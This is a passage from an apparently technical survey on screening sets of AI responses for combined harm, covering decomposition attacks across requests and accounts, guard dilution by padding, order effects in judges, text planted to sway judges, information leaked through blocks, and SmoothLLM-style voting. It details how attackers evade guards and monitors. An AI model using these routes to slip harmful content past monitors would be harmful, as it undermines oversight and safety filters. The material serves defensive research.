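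A ledger has both properties if it identifies the pieces correctly. The same pieces make the same list in any order, and extra pieces can't make a complete list incomplete. But when the service releases responses one at a time, their order determines which one it withholds. If the street comes first, the service withholds the house number and town.

A language model that reads the responses together guarantees neither property, but sorting the responses first removes the effect of arrival order. This works well with a buffer of the m highest-scoring responses, because the buffer holds the same responses whatever order they arrived in, unless scores tie.

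To guarantee the second property, the system could judge every subset and block the whole set if any subset looks harmful. For ten responses, that takes 1,023 judgements. Judging only single responses and pairs takes 55, and it still guarantees the property and covers any harm that needs just two responses. However, every extra judgement adds another chance of a false alarm. Keeping an alarm in force once the judge has raised it takes less computation, but the verdict can then depend on the order in which the judge reads the responses.

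| Design | Work for k responses | One harmful response | Combined harm | Order has no effect | Extra responses can't clear a set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | k short checks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sum of scores | k short checks | Only if θ is low enough | Sometimes | Yes | Yes |
| One judge reads everything | One check that grows with k | Yes | Yes | Only if sorted | No |
| Summary, then judge | k updates and a short check | If the summary keeps it | If the summary keeps it | No | No |
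| Buffer of m responses | k short checks and one check of up to m responses | Usually | If every piece looks suspicious | Yes, if sorted | No |
| Ledger | k checks for pieces and quick comparisons | If listed | If listed | Yes | Yes |

The "yes" entries for catching harm assume that the scores and judgements are accurate.

### How much a buffer helps

The main test of a buffer concerns users who send many different prompts. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) report it in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, previously titled *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries*. They wrote 50 difficult biology questions that safety-trained models usually refuse. GPT-5 answered 1.3% correctly when asked directly. When a small model split the questions into parts and combined GPT-5's answers, the figure rose to 50.6%.

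The defender had to distinguish parts of these refused questions from parts of WMDP questions, which the models answer freely. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues measured detection by AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random harmful item above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. Llama Guard 3, checking one prompt at a time, scored 0.60 on decomposed questions. Training it on a fifth of the data raised this to 0.76.

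The joint test used simulated users with between 10 and 400 earlier prompts. The trained guard scored each prompt, and the buffer kept up to 30 of the highest-scoring ones, sorted from most to least harmful. A judge model then used the buffer to classify the user as an attacker or not. With the trained guard as judge, the AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. With Llama 3 70B, a stronger judge, it rose from 0.71 to 0.86 using the same kind of buffer. Some of the gain may come from judging users instead of prompts, because a user's history contains more evidence than a single prompt.

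The buffer also improved *precision*, the share of flagged users who are attackers. A simpler defence that read only the latest prompts worked when about half of an attacker's prompts were harmful. But attackers could ask enough harmless questions that the defence no longer read the harmful ones. The buffer kept the suspicious prompts, but this tactic still significantly raised the false-alarm rate for every classifier tested.

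Precision also depends on how common attackers are. In an invented example, a monitor catches 80% of attackers and wrongly flags 10% of honest users. If half of all users are attackers, 89% of the flagged users are attackers. If one user in 1,000 is an attacker, the figure is only 0.8%.

### Reading requests or responses

The buffer test used only prompts, as did an earlier sequential monitor that Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025 with a dataset called DecomposedHarm. The monitor judges a user's accumulated requests after each new one. Pramod and colleagues report that the dataset splits harmful tasks for AI agents into series of harmless-looking requests, checked by humans, and that mixing in random harmless requests makes the harmful tasks harder to recognise.

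Shen and colleagues argue that a monitor should also read the responses, because the same questions might get only general advice from one model and the missing technical detail from another. Their monitor, TurnGate, reads the conversation so far and the next response before the user receives it. It blocks the response if adding it to the conversation would provide enough information to carry out a harmful task.

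The dataset contains 8,000 harmful and 8,000 harmless conversations about chemistry and cybersecurity. The harmless conversations use technical vocabulary similar to that of the harmful ones. An attacking program explored different series of questions, and an evaluator marked the turn at which each successful attack had gathered enough information. TurnGate, a model with 4 billion parameters, learned from these labels when to block. The table gives percentages of conversations in the test set.

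| Monitor | What it reads | Harmless conversations blocked | Harmful ones missed | Blocked too early | Blocked at the right turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Requests and responses | 0.2 | 99.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5.2, prompted as a judge | Requests and responses | 17.4 | 78.7 | 7.3 | 13.9 |
| Sequential monitor with GPT-5.2 | Requests | 35.2 | 41.2 | 29.6 | 29.2 |
| 4B model trained on whole-conversation labels | Requests and responses | 39.1 | 8.9 | 62.9 | 28.2 |
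| TurnGate | Requests and responses | 16.6 | 17.7 | 40.9 | 41.4 |

GPT-5.2 missed more than three quarters of the attacks even when it could read the full conversation, and Llama Guard missed nearly all of them. Training made a large difference. Without it, the small model that became TurnGate missed 70.8% of the attacks when given only a prompt telling it what to do. The table doesn't show how much reading the responses helped, because TurnGate and the sequential monitor differ in both training and input.

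TurnGate also did worse on unfamiliar subjects. After training only on chemistry, it missed 50.3% of cybersecurity attacks, compared with 20.8% for a version trained on cybersecurity. An attacker that changed course after refusals succeeded on 26% of goals in one round of five attempts, and on just under 68% in five rounds. These were the lowest rates among the defences compared, but they are high for a service that attackers can query repeatedly.

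### When attackers use many accounts

A monitor that follows one user can miss an attack spread over several accounts. *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the service can't tell which requests come from the same person. It turns each request into a list of numbers, using a model trained to give similar numbers to parts of the same harmful task, and blocks a new request if its numbers are close enough to those of an earlier one. A separate check recognises near-repeats of earlier requests and gives them the same verdict, so that popular harmless questions don't look like coordinated attacks.

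TwinGate blocked at least one request in about 76% of harmful tasks, with a false-alarm rate below 0.2%. A version of the sequential monitor that stored a fixed number of requests had a false-alarm rate above 10%. In one test, TwinGate's first block came on average at request 2.65, when the attacker already had one or two answers. An adaptive attacker with full knowledge of TwinGate succeeded at most 18% of the time, compared with about 99% with no defence.

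These results depend heavily on what honest users ask. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* retested TwinGate with honest requests for the same programming functions that attackers needed. Settings that refused no more than 1% of those requests blocked 43% to 63% of ordinary, unrelated traffic.

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues also group similar requests, but they use a language model to judge the suspicious groups. They tested their monitor on cyberattacks in which one AI agent gave narrow, innocent-looking tasks to others working through separate accounts. A standard monitor caught these attacks only a fifth as often as it caught earlier kinds. The new monitor caught them about 30% earlier, although its advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew very large. It also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused similar prompts across accounts.

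Its cost per request is roughly

one standard check + dM + M log M + qC.

Here M is the number of groups, d is how many numbers describe each request, C is the computation the language-model judge needs, and q is 1 if the request triggers that judge and 0 otherwise. Most requests don't trigger it, so the monitor adds negligible delay for about 99% of traffic.

### Whether the alarm comes at the right time

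Pramod and colleagues' benchmark, from October 2026, has about 6,200 conversations involving AI agents, including prompt injections and decomposition attacks adapted from DecomposedHarm. For each harmful conversation, the researchers marked a *harm window*, from the agent's first harmful commitment to the completion of the harmful goal. A monitor gets credit for timing only if its first alarm falls inside the window.

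The table covers four of the 17 configurations, all running on the same Gemma 4 model. The miss rates and timing figures are for a false-alarm rate of at most 10% on harmless conversations.

| Monitor | AUC, decomposition | Miss rate, decomposition | First alarm in the window, decomposition | AUC, prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges the current message alone | 0.904 | 21.6% | 33.4% | 0.921 |
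| Reads the history, judges the tasks as a whole | 0.960 | 4.4% | 16.6% | 0.521 |
| Reads the history, judges the agent's current action | 0.952 | 5.7% | 43.3% | 0.985 |
| Extracts quotations, then judges them | 0.953 | 6.8% | 49.5% | 0.990 |

Monitors missed far fewer decomposition attacks when they read the history. However, the monitor with the lowest miss rate had the worst timing, mostly because it raised alarms before the agent had done anything harmful. It also performed close to chance on prompt injections. Asking what the agent was doing worked better across both kinds of attack than asking whether the tasks sounded harmful.

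On most models, monitors that judged the agent's actions also flagged between 28% and 48% of conversations in which the agent refused its first chance to do something harmful. A joint screener could make the same mistake and block a set of candidates that are all refusals, even though they reveal nothing.

A single Gemma model wrote most of the conversations, including the simulated results of the agents' actions, so real attacks may be harder to recognise. The timing figures are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the thresholds that worked best on the test data. Choosing them on separate data reduced the share of well-timed alarms on decomposition attacks by about 12 percentage points.

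### What is easier when there is only one prompt

These monitors judge series of requests or actions, and none of the tests used several responses to one unchanged prompt. A monitor that reads only requests would see the same prompt each time and have nothing to combine. TurnGate's approach applies more directly because it is based on what the user would have after receiving the next response.

A candidate list is already one group, so the service can skip the search through M groups that Brown, Bhargav and colleagues' monitor requires. The service only has to score each response and sometimes call the judge.

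*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* shows the value of knowing who receives the answers. A ledger that recorded exactly what each request supplied, and pooled all users' requests, had to refuse about 22% of honest requests for the same functions to stop every attack. With a separate ledger for each account, attackers who kept opening new accounts always succeeded. In theory, knowing who would combine the answers could let a ledger stop every attack without refusing any of those honest requests. A list of responses goes to one user, so a filter has this information for the responses in the list, but not for answers the user collected elsewhere.

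Most response sets are also small enough for the screener to keep every response, so it doesn't have to guess which pieces will matter. For example, a buffer with room for 30 items can hold a full list of eight responses. An attacker can't hide a harmful response among answers to hundreds of unrelated questions, but can use the prompt to request padding inside each response. Because all the responses answer one prompt, the judge can read that prompt once and look across the responses for parts of a single answer.

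Some settings would still need new tests. A threshold for adding up scores across a user's questions may be wrong for a list of candidate responses to one prompt, because those responses often resemble each other and their harm scores tend to rise and fall together. Eight borderline scores may reflect one borderline idea repeated eight times, whereas eight separate questions could provide more independent evidence.

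### Waiting for the last response

A judge can't give a verdict on a complete set until the slowest response is finished. If each response independently has a 10% chance of taking longer than 20 seconds, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten will. The judge then needs time to read the set.

If the service shows the text sooner, it can't take back what the user has read or a program has saved. TwinGate avoids the delay by judging the request while the model is still processing it, before it generates any text, but this means TwinGate can't check what the responses reveal.

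A service could instead release the responses one at a time. It checks the first alone, then the second together with the first, and so on, withholding any response that would complete something harmful. This can prevent combined harm without delaying the first response until the last is ready. For ten responses, the judge would have to read 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 responses, counting repeats, unless it can reuse its earlier work. The service also can no longer block the whole set, because if the fifth response shows that the prompt was an attack, the user already has the first four.

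*THRD* (2026) describes a defence for conversations that accepts more risk to avoid delaying responses. It judges each response after the user has received it, then uses the verdict to decide what to do at the next turn. *THRD* argues that one partly helpful response rarely completes a harmful task, so the system can still step in before the attack succeeds. This may work when a user regenerates answers, provided the system flags the attack before the user gets the final piece. It doesn't work for a list that arrives all at once, because the user has every piece before the next turn.

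Another compromise is to use quick scores to identify suspicious sets and have a judge read only those before release. This works for the address example if the two partial addresses score high enough to trigger the judge. If each piece looks ordinary, the filter releases the set without a joint check.

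## What new ways to fail does joint screening bring?

When a judge reads several responses in one input, each response becomes part of the context for judging the others. This lets a joint screener catch combined harm, but it also lets one response distort the verdict on another. Even a correct verdict can cause problems, because removing part of a set gives an attacker information and may deprive an honest user of harmless answers. Hardly anyone has tested these failures on response sets. Most of the evidence comes from databases, AI agents, guards that read long texts, and judges that compare answers.

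### Harmless text crowds out the harmful part

Developers train and test guard models mostly on short texts. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 13 guard models on longer ones, hiding short harmful or harmless texts in neutral Wikipedia passages and varying the total length from 256 to 32,768 words. Two of the models were tested in both a strict and a loose setting. The table gives the percentage of harmful texts that some of the guards caught, and the average for all 13 (using the strict settings).

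| Guard | 256 words | 1,024 words | 4,096 words | 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 86.4 | 76.3 | 13.7 | 0.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66.1 | 37.7 | 25.9 | 14.5 |
| GuardReasoner | 88.4 | 78.5 | 63.3 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3Guard | 87.9 | 84.6 | 80.0 | 33.5 |
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard | 83.7 | 81.6 | 81.3 | 68.9 |
| Average of 13 | 76.0 | 63.7 | 44.9 | 25.1 |

Length explains only part of the drop. In a control test, Chen and colleagues filled the input with copies of the harmful text instead of Wikipedia text, and average detection fell only from 85.4% to 67.5%. The larger drop with Wikipedia text comes mainly from *dilution*, which means that the harmful text makes up a smaller share of the input. A language model weights the tokens in its input when it produces a verdict. In six guards that the researchers examined closely, the weight on the harmful text fell by a factor of three to five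 between the shortest and longest inputs. When they hid everything except the harmful text from these guards, detection on long inputs rose from 47.8% to 70.2%.

Ten responses of 400 words come to about 4,000 words, but the guards would probably do better on them than the 4,096-word column suggests. One harmful response in ten makes up a tenth of the input, and many of the hidden texts made up less. Responses to one question also share a topic, and the guards did slightly better when the filler resembled the harmful text. But an attacker can ask for long, padded responses, and the guards missed harmful text about as often in real chat conversations as in Wikipedia text.

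Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, tested models on input that looks more like a response set. They gave three small models a numbered list of unrelated sentences, asked which were toxic, offensive or hateful, and compared the results with judging the same sentences one at a time. When Llama 3 8B judged sentences from a hate-speech dataset individually, it flagged 71% of them, although only 38% were hateful. When it read them as a list, it flagged closer to the true number but missed more of the harmful ones. Ghorbanpour and Fraser suggest that a list may help a model estimate how many sentences are harmful without helping it identify which ones. If the same is true of responses, dilution would do more damage to a system that removes individual responses than to one that blocks the whole set, which only has to detect whether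 the set contains any harm.

The obvious remedy is to split the input into chunks, check each one separately and block the whole input if the guard flags any chunk. Chen and colleagues tested this on six guards, choosing the chunk size by input length. Against an attack that hides harmful instructions in long harmless text, average detection rose from 65.0% to 81.3%. But the guards had to process up to 2.9 times as many tokens, and false alarms on the main test rose from 16.9% to 29.4%. With 512-word chunks, the false-alarm rate rose from 14.2% for one chunk to 22.2% for eight and 34.9% for 64.

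For a response set, though, the natural chunk is one response, so chunking turns the joint screener back into a single-response filter, which can't detect combined harm. A service could run both separate and joint checks, but the joint check would still suffer from dilution. Screening the responses in pairs limits the dilution, but with ten responses the judge has to process each one nine times, and it still misses harm that needs three responses.

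Chen and colleagues also tried making a guard's most relevant internal components give more weight to the likely harmful text. This used fewer tokens, at most 1.8 times the original number, and raised false alarms only to 21.9%, but it improved detection less and requires access to the guard's internals. A developer can at least measure the problem before relying on a guard, as *AprielGuard* (2025) did by placing harmful content at different depths in long documents.

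### The order of the responses changes the verdict

The position of harmful text in the input also affects whether a guard catches it. In the Wikipedia tests, guards checking responses caught harmful text most often at the beginning and missed more of it in the middle. At 16,384 words, the detection rate averaged 18 percentage points lower in the middle than at the ends. A joint screener could therefore block a set when the harmful response comes first and pass the same set when it comes fifth.

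Researchers have studied order effects mainly in judges that choose the better of two answers. If a judge prefers answer A, it should still prefer A when the two answers swap places. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested this on 1,120 pairs and found inconsistent verdicts on 25% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44% for a small Qwen3 model and 76% for Llama 3 8B. Newer and larger judges are also inconsistent. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), swapping two summaries reversed between 24% and 53% of verdicts, depending on the judge.

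These rates probably overstate the danger for safety screening. The judges in the summary test had to pick a winner, and when two summaries are equally good, their order may determine the choice. A screener has to judge whether a set is harmful, and that question more often has a clear answer. The effect may also be weaker in longer lists. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) had a judge rank five responses 15,000 times. Without any order effect, each position would win 20% of the time, but the measured shares ranged from 17.9% to 22.4%.

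But the order of the answers can strongly affect a judge's verdicts on particular questions even when its average effect is small. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini favoured the first answer on 17 of 29 questions, which could easily be chance. Yet order had a statistically significant effect on its verdicts for 24 of the 29. An attacker needs only one set of answers that the judge passes in the order it happens to read them.

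Using a small judge to save money may be riskier when the judge has to process more at once. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) compared checking several criteria in one call with checking each separately. A 3-billion-parameter judge became more permissive when it checked the criteria together, especially on those near the start and middle of the list, while a 20-billion-parameter judge changed much less. However, the experiment used several criteria, not several responses.

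The standard remedy for order effects with two responses is to ask the judge twice, once in each order. Ten responses have 3,628,800 orders, so a service could try only a few. Sorting the responses makes the verdict repeatable but doesn't make it right, because some response still has to go in the middle. Repeating the check in the same order doesn't help either. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a puzzle-solving system that runs its judge three times on all the candidate solutions in one fixed order, and lists this as a limitation.

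Shuffling prevents any one position from always having the advantage, but it gives a persistent attacker another chance with each attempt. Suppose the judge misses a harmful set in 10% of orders. An attacker who gets ten independent shuffles has a 65% chance of at least one miss. If the service checks three random orders each time and blocks the set when any check flags it, the chance over ten attempts falls to about 1%, assuming the misses are independent. That triples the computation and adds false alarms. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) trains a linear probe to predict from the judge's internal numbers whether swapping two answers would change its choice. With a reliable probe, the service could run the extra checks only on doubtful cases.

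### One response can interfere with the judge

A response can also contain text addressed to the judge, such as a false statement that a human has already approved everything in the list. In a single-response filter, such text can affect only the verdict on its own response. A joint screener reads all the responses together, so one manipulative response could get the whole set released.

Some direct evidence shows that text under review can disrupt a guard. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, long prompts contained many examples of a chatbot answering harmful questions. One guard, YuFeng-XGuard, followed the pattern of the examples instead of its own answer format, and 88% of its outputs were unreadable as verdicts. The researchers counted unreadable outputs as misses, so its detection rate was only 11%. Checking the prompt in chunks raised the rate to 100%. A service can also block any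 text that gets an unreadable verdict, but it would then block harmless text that confuses the guard.

Adding more judges is not a dependable remedy, because text tuned against one known agent can also sway the joint verdict of a panel, as Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *Can an Individual Manipulate the Collective Decisions of Multi-Agents?*

A manipulative instruction might be split across several responses, so that no single response contains all of it. Lee, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Divide and Inject* that AI agents can piece together a malicious instruction from fragments in separate tool outputs and then act on it. A judge that reads several responses might do the same with an instruction to pass the set, and checking each response for manipulation beforehand might miss the fragments. This is an inference from the result on agents, and the attack is untested on judges.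 The attacker would also have to get the fragments into the responses, usually through the prompt, where another filter might find them.

The surest protection is to keep untrusted text away from the part of the system that decides. *PerceptFence* (2026) describes an assistant that can see a user's shared screen. Its output guard compares the assistant's output with fixed phrases and patterns. The guard never receives on-screen text or the user's speech, so instructions planted there can't influence it. Used without the system's other controls, the guard blocked all output in the sensitive test cases.

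A joint screener has to read the responses to check them, but a ledger can be built so that no model call reads more than one. A separate call identifies the pieces in each response, and ordinary code compares the pieces. Text in one response could then mislead only the call that reads it. This requires a model call for every response, and a ledger covers only tasks listed in advance.

### What an attacker learns from a block

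Database researchers found decades ago that a refusal can reveal the information it is meant to protect. Suppose a database answers questions about groups of people but must not reveal any individual's value. A program called an *auditor* checks each new question against the earlier answers and refuses it if answering would reveal someone's value.

Shmatikov's *Query Auditing* gives an example from the computer scientist Kobbi Nissim. Three people each have a secret number. A user asks for the sum, and the answer is 15. The user then asks for the largest of the three, and the auditor refuses.

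If the largest number were 9, the auditor could safely say so. The user would learn that one person has 9 and the other two numbers add up to 6, but not who has which. The auditor could also safely answer if the largest number were anything else above 5. It can't be below 5, because the three numbers would then add up to less than 15. The answer identifies individual values only if the largest number is exactly 5, in which case all three are 5. The refusal therefore reveals all three numbers, just as the answer would have.

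Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim proposed a way to avoid this in *Simulatable auditing* (2005), whose 2013 journal version is titled *Denials leak information*. A *simulatable* auditor uses only the questions and the earlier answers to decide whether to refuse, without looking at the answer to the new question. The user has the same information and could predict the decision, so the refusal reveals nothing new about the data. In the example, the numbers might all be 5, so once the auditor has given the sum, it refuses to give the largest number whatever the real values are. The drawback is that it also refuses when the numbers are 2, 4 and 9 and the answer would have been safe.

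Removing some responses from a set can leak information in the same way. Suppose a filter has access to a four-digit code and removes every response that correctly states the last digit. An attacker asks for 50 responses, each with a random guess at that digit, and receives only the wrong guesses. About 95% of the time, these include all nine wrong digits, so the attacker can identify the right digit as the missing one. The model doesn't need access to the code, because the information comes from the filter.

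This would also work against a single-response filter, but a joint screener can reveal how responses fit together. In the address example, a screener might withhold the story containing the house number and town only because the attacker already has the street. If the attacker requests that story in a new session and receives it, they know that it completes something they already have.

The release rule limits how much an attacker can learn from one request. Blocking the whole set gives the attacker one yes-or-no answer. Removing responses individually from a set of ten can produce 1,024 patterns, which carry as much information as ten yes-or-no answers. Google's and Microsoft's interfaces make the pattern easy to read because they mark each blocked response. An attacker testing ten variations on a forbidden answer can therefore see which ones passed. Blocking the whole set slows this down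 but doesn't prevent it, since the attacker can ask for one response at a time.

A truly simulatable filter would have to decide from the prompt and the responses it had already released, without reading the new one. It would then no longer be an output filter, and it would block many harmless responses to prompts that might produce harmful ones. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* describes a database auditor that works out what a refusal reveals and accounts for it in later decisions. This should allow more answers than simulatable auditing. However, the auditor must calculate exactly what a refusal implies, which is possible for sums and maximums but hard to imagine for ordinary prose.

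A service could instead replace each removed response with a new one, so that the user always receives the full number. That requires extra generation, and the delay might still reveal the removal. Espiritu and Cash (2026), in *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control*, studied a similar delay in databases that run a query on all their records and then remove the ones the user may not see. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, a query took measurably longer when it matched hidden records. An attacker could therefore test whether any hidden value lay in a given range, and find the value by repeatedly halving the range. With a million possibilities, this takes about 20 halvings. Espiritu and Cash used this method to reconstruct entire hidden records. Making every request equally slow would hide the delay, but honest users would have to wait too.

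Explaining why something was blocked can also help attackers. *FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) studied guards that approve or reject the actions of AI agents, with attackers who read each rejection message. Attacks succeeded 30.3% of the time when the guard gave no specific reason, and 39.3% when it gave explanations based on hand-written rules. The researchers then had a guard and an attacker improve against each other over several rounds, so that the guard learned which explanations attackers could exploit. With the resulting messages, attacks succeeded 31.1% of the time, and the share of legitimate tasks that agents completed under attack was 9.8 percentage points higher. So a service can explain some of its decisions fairly safely, but it has to test the explanations against attackers.

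### Honest users lose harmless responses

A guard that gives no reason for its rejections can stop honest users from getting legitimate tasks done. In an example from Man and colleagues, a user asks an agent to read a landlord's notices and adjust the rent payment. One notice raises the rent by €100, but a third party has planted an instruction in it to send the money to a different account. The agent prepares a payment with the new amount and the new account, and the guard rejects it. If the guard gives no reason, the agent abandons the task without making the legitimate change to the rent.

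Planted text could also get a whole response set blocked. Suppose a shopper asks for five summaries of a product's reviews, and a competitor has posted a review containing a passage that the filter always flags. Each summary independently has a 20% chance of quoting it. If the filter screens each summary separately and removes only those it flags, the shopper loses one on average. If joint screening blocks the whole set when any summary is flagged, the shopper has a 67% chance of losing all five.

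Nobody seems to have tested this attack on response sets, but Man and colleagues tested a similar one on agents. Their attackers altered what an agent read while it worked for an honest user. The table gives the results, in percentages, for agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Guard | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed, no attacker | Legitimate tasks completed, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
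| None | 66.3 | 87.3 | 86.6 |
| FORK, running on Qwen3-32B | 19.5 | 87.0 | 78.6 |
| FORK, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.3 | 87.5 | 84.7 |

With the weaker guard model, the share of tasks completed for honest users fell by 8.4 percentage points when an attacker was present, compared with 0.7 points when there was no guard. Some of those tasks may have failed because the attack distracted the agent, not because the guard refused something legitimate. The stronger guard model stopped more attacks, and completion fell by only 2.8 points, so a better guard reduces both problems, though each check costs more.

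Even without an attacker, false alarms do more harm when the system blocks the whole set, because a larger set is more likely to produce at least one. Removing only the responsible response avoids this, but a joint verdict doesn't always identify it. In the address example, removing either half is enough, so the system can keep the more useful one.

Choosing which responses to remove gets harder when there are more harmful combinations. If the second story forms a harmful pair with each of the first, third and fourth, removing the second is enough, but a system that deals with one pair at a time might remove the other three. With ten responses, a system can compare all 1,024 ways of keeping or removing them and choose the one that keeps the most without leaving a harmful pair, provided the judge has correctly identified every such pair.

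An approach that needs less computation is to remove one response at a time and have the judge check whether the rest are safe. This takes ten extra checks for ten responses, but it fails when the set contains two harmful pairs with no response in common. Removing any one response leaves at least one harmful pair, so no single response appears responsible.

A service can also treat a flagged passage differently depending on its source. FORK's software labels each piece of text as coming from the user, a tool or an earlier decision, so the guard doesn't have to infer the source from the wording. A response filter with similar labels could remove a passage that came from a product review without treating the user as an attacker, which would matter if the service suspends accounts after several blocks. But the labels have to carry over into the response, and a model that paraphrases five reviews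 in one paragraph doesn't mark which words came from which review.

### The screener checks the wrong set

A joint screener can judge every set it receives correctly and still fail because a set is incomplete. If it treats each request as a new set, it lets both halves of the customer's address through when they arrive in separate requests. The same happens if the second half comes from another session, another account or another company's model.

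Matching pieces can easily end up in different sets even without planning. If two of them are placed at random among ten requests, each screened separately, there is a 90% chance that they fall in different requests. An attacker who knows where one set ends and the next begins can always separate them.

A set can also contain too many responses. A company account may have hundreds of users, and a screener that combines all their responses might block a harmless answer because a different user received the other part of a harmful combination. The set should also exclude responses that the service generated but never released, but it should include any text that a user received before a streaming filter stopped the response, since that text may be part of a harmful combination.

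Often nobody knows which responses to screen together. A provider may not know which responses an application shows its users, and the application's developer may not know what those users have received elsewhere.

The remedy for regenerated responses is a stateful monitor that checks each new response against those already released. This requires storage and raises privacy concerns, and dilution becomes a problem again as the record grows. The monitor also needs a rule for deciding when a reworded question counts as the same question. A strict rule misses small changes, while a loose one groups unrelated questions together. The earlier tests of decomposition attacks found that keeping separate records for each account lets attackers through, while pooling records across accounts blocks many honest requests.

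The release rule can't correct a wrongly drawn set, but it affects most of the other failures. In the table, "argument only" marks failures inferred by reasoning or analogy and not directly tested on a comparable screener.

| Failure | Block the whole set | Remove some | Return one | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilution hides harm | Yes | Yes, and it may remove the wrong response | Only if the harmful response is the one returned | Measured on long texts |
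| Order changes the verdict | Yes | Yes | Yes, especially if the judge compares responses to choose one | Measured on judges of quality and guards reading long texts |
| One response sways the verdict on others | Yes | Yes | Yes, but only one response gets out | Argument only for response sets; measured disruption of one guard |
| Fragments combine inside the judge | Yes | Yes | Yes, but only one response gets out | Argument only for judges; measured in agents |
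| Blocks reveal information | One yes-or-no answer per request | Most affected | Little, if the system hides the other verdicts | Argument only for response sets; proved for databases |
| Planted text or a false alarm costs harmless responses | Most affected | Usually loses only the flagged responses | Least affected | Argument only for response sets; measured in agents |
| The system blames the wrong response | No | Yes | Only if it rejects the best response | Argument only |
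| The set leaves out earlier responses | Yes | Yes | Yes, across requests | Argument only for regenerated responses; measured for separate accounts |

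## Can a system generate extra responses to make its answer safer?

A system that returns only one response can still generate several and use the others to decide what to release. The user never receives the extra drafts and can't combine them, so the any-response risk is the chance that the released response is harmful. Extra drafts can lower that risk if the system treats them as evidence about the prompt, but they can also raise it, because each draft is another chance for a harmful response to get past the filter.

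### Voting over altered copies of the prompt

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023), an early method of this kind, defends against jailbreaks that use a string of odd-looking characters to make a model answer a harmful request. Attackers can find these strings with a program, but the strings often stop working when a few of their characters change. SmoothLLM therefore makes N copies of the prompt and randomly changes some of the characters in each, typically 5% to 20%. The model answers every copy, and a checker labels each response as jailbroken or safe. The system then returns a random response with the majority label, treating a tie as safe. This takes N model calls instead of one, plus N checks.

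Without the defence, the best-known attack of this type succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and about half the time on Llama 2. Using two altered copies of the prompt reduced those rates to 13.9% and 3.1%, and using more than six reduced both below 1%. The altered prompts also make ordinary answers worse. On a test of everyday physical reasoning, Llama 2's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 70.3% when the defence used 20 copies with 5% of characters changed.

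If each copy independently has a chance α of producing a safe response, the safe label wins with probability

Σ C(N, t) α^t (1 − α)^(N − t), for t from N/2 (rounded up) to N.

With ten copies and an α of 80%, the system returns a harmful response only 0.6% of the time, compared with 20% for a single copy. But the rate rises to 63% if α is 40%, and to 97% if α is 20%. Voting makes the more common outcome even more likely, so it makes a strong attack more effective. This is partly because, when most responses are jailbroken, SmoothLLM returns one of them, even though the checker has just labelled it as jailbroken.

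Robey and colleagues calculated how often the defence succeeds by assuming that an attack always fails once at least k characters of its string have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, found that success declines gradually instead. For one attack on Llama 2, the success rate after k changes was roughly

0.292e^(−0.376k) + 0.013,

which falls below 5% at six changes and never below 1.3%. Their example is a 240-character prompt in which 100 characters belong to the attack string. Changing 24 characters at random alters at least six in the string about 98% of the time, so each copy is safe at least 93% of the time. They suggest ten copies to guarantee a 95% success rate for the defence. By the voting formula, two would be enough, because one safe response out of two is a tie.

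### When the meaning of the prompt is the attack

Changing characters does much less against a jailbreak written in ordinary language, because a few typing errors don't change the meaning of, for example, a role-play story. In the original tests, SmoothLLM only halved the success of PAIR's fluent rewritten prompts on Vicuna and GPT-4. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) replaced the random characters with paraphrases, summaries and similar rewrites, and kept the vote. But a persuasive request is still persuasive when it is faithfully paraphrased.

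In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested these defences on six open models with 100 jailbreak prompts, most from public sources. A third defence hides 30% of the words and has the model fill them in before the vote. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM, 10 copies | Rewrites, 7 copies | Hidden words, 7 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
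| Phi-4 | 24 | 38 | 32 | 36 |
| Granite 4.1 | 56 | 49 | 62.5 | 28 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 4 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Gemma 4, OLMo 3.1 and Qwen 3.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of all six | 13.3 | 15.2 | 16.0 | 10.7 |

On average, making seven to ten times as many model calls barely improved safety. The one large improvement was for Granite with hidden words, where filling in the gaps may have removed part of the role-play. Pratap and colleagues suggest that SmoothLLM made Phi-4 less safe because the random characters disrupted its tendency to refuse. The vote could also have contributed, by making prompts that work slightly more than half the time work nearly always. The drop in safety may be partly chance, since its p-value was about 0.03 and the study compared 30 pairs of model and defence. None of the prompts targeted a particular defence, so the results don't cover adaptive attacks.

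### Majority verdict with a fallback refusal

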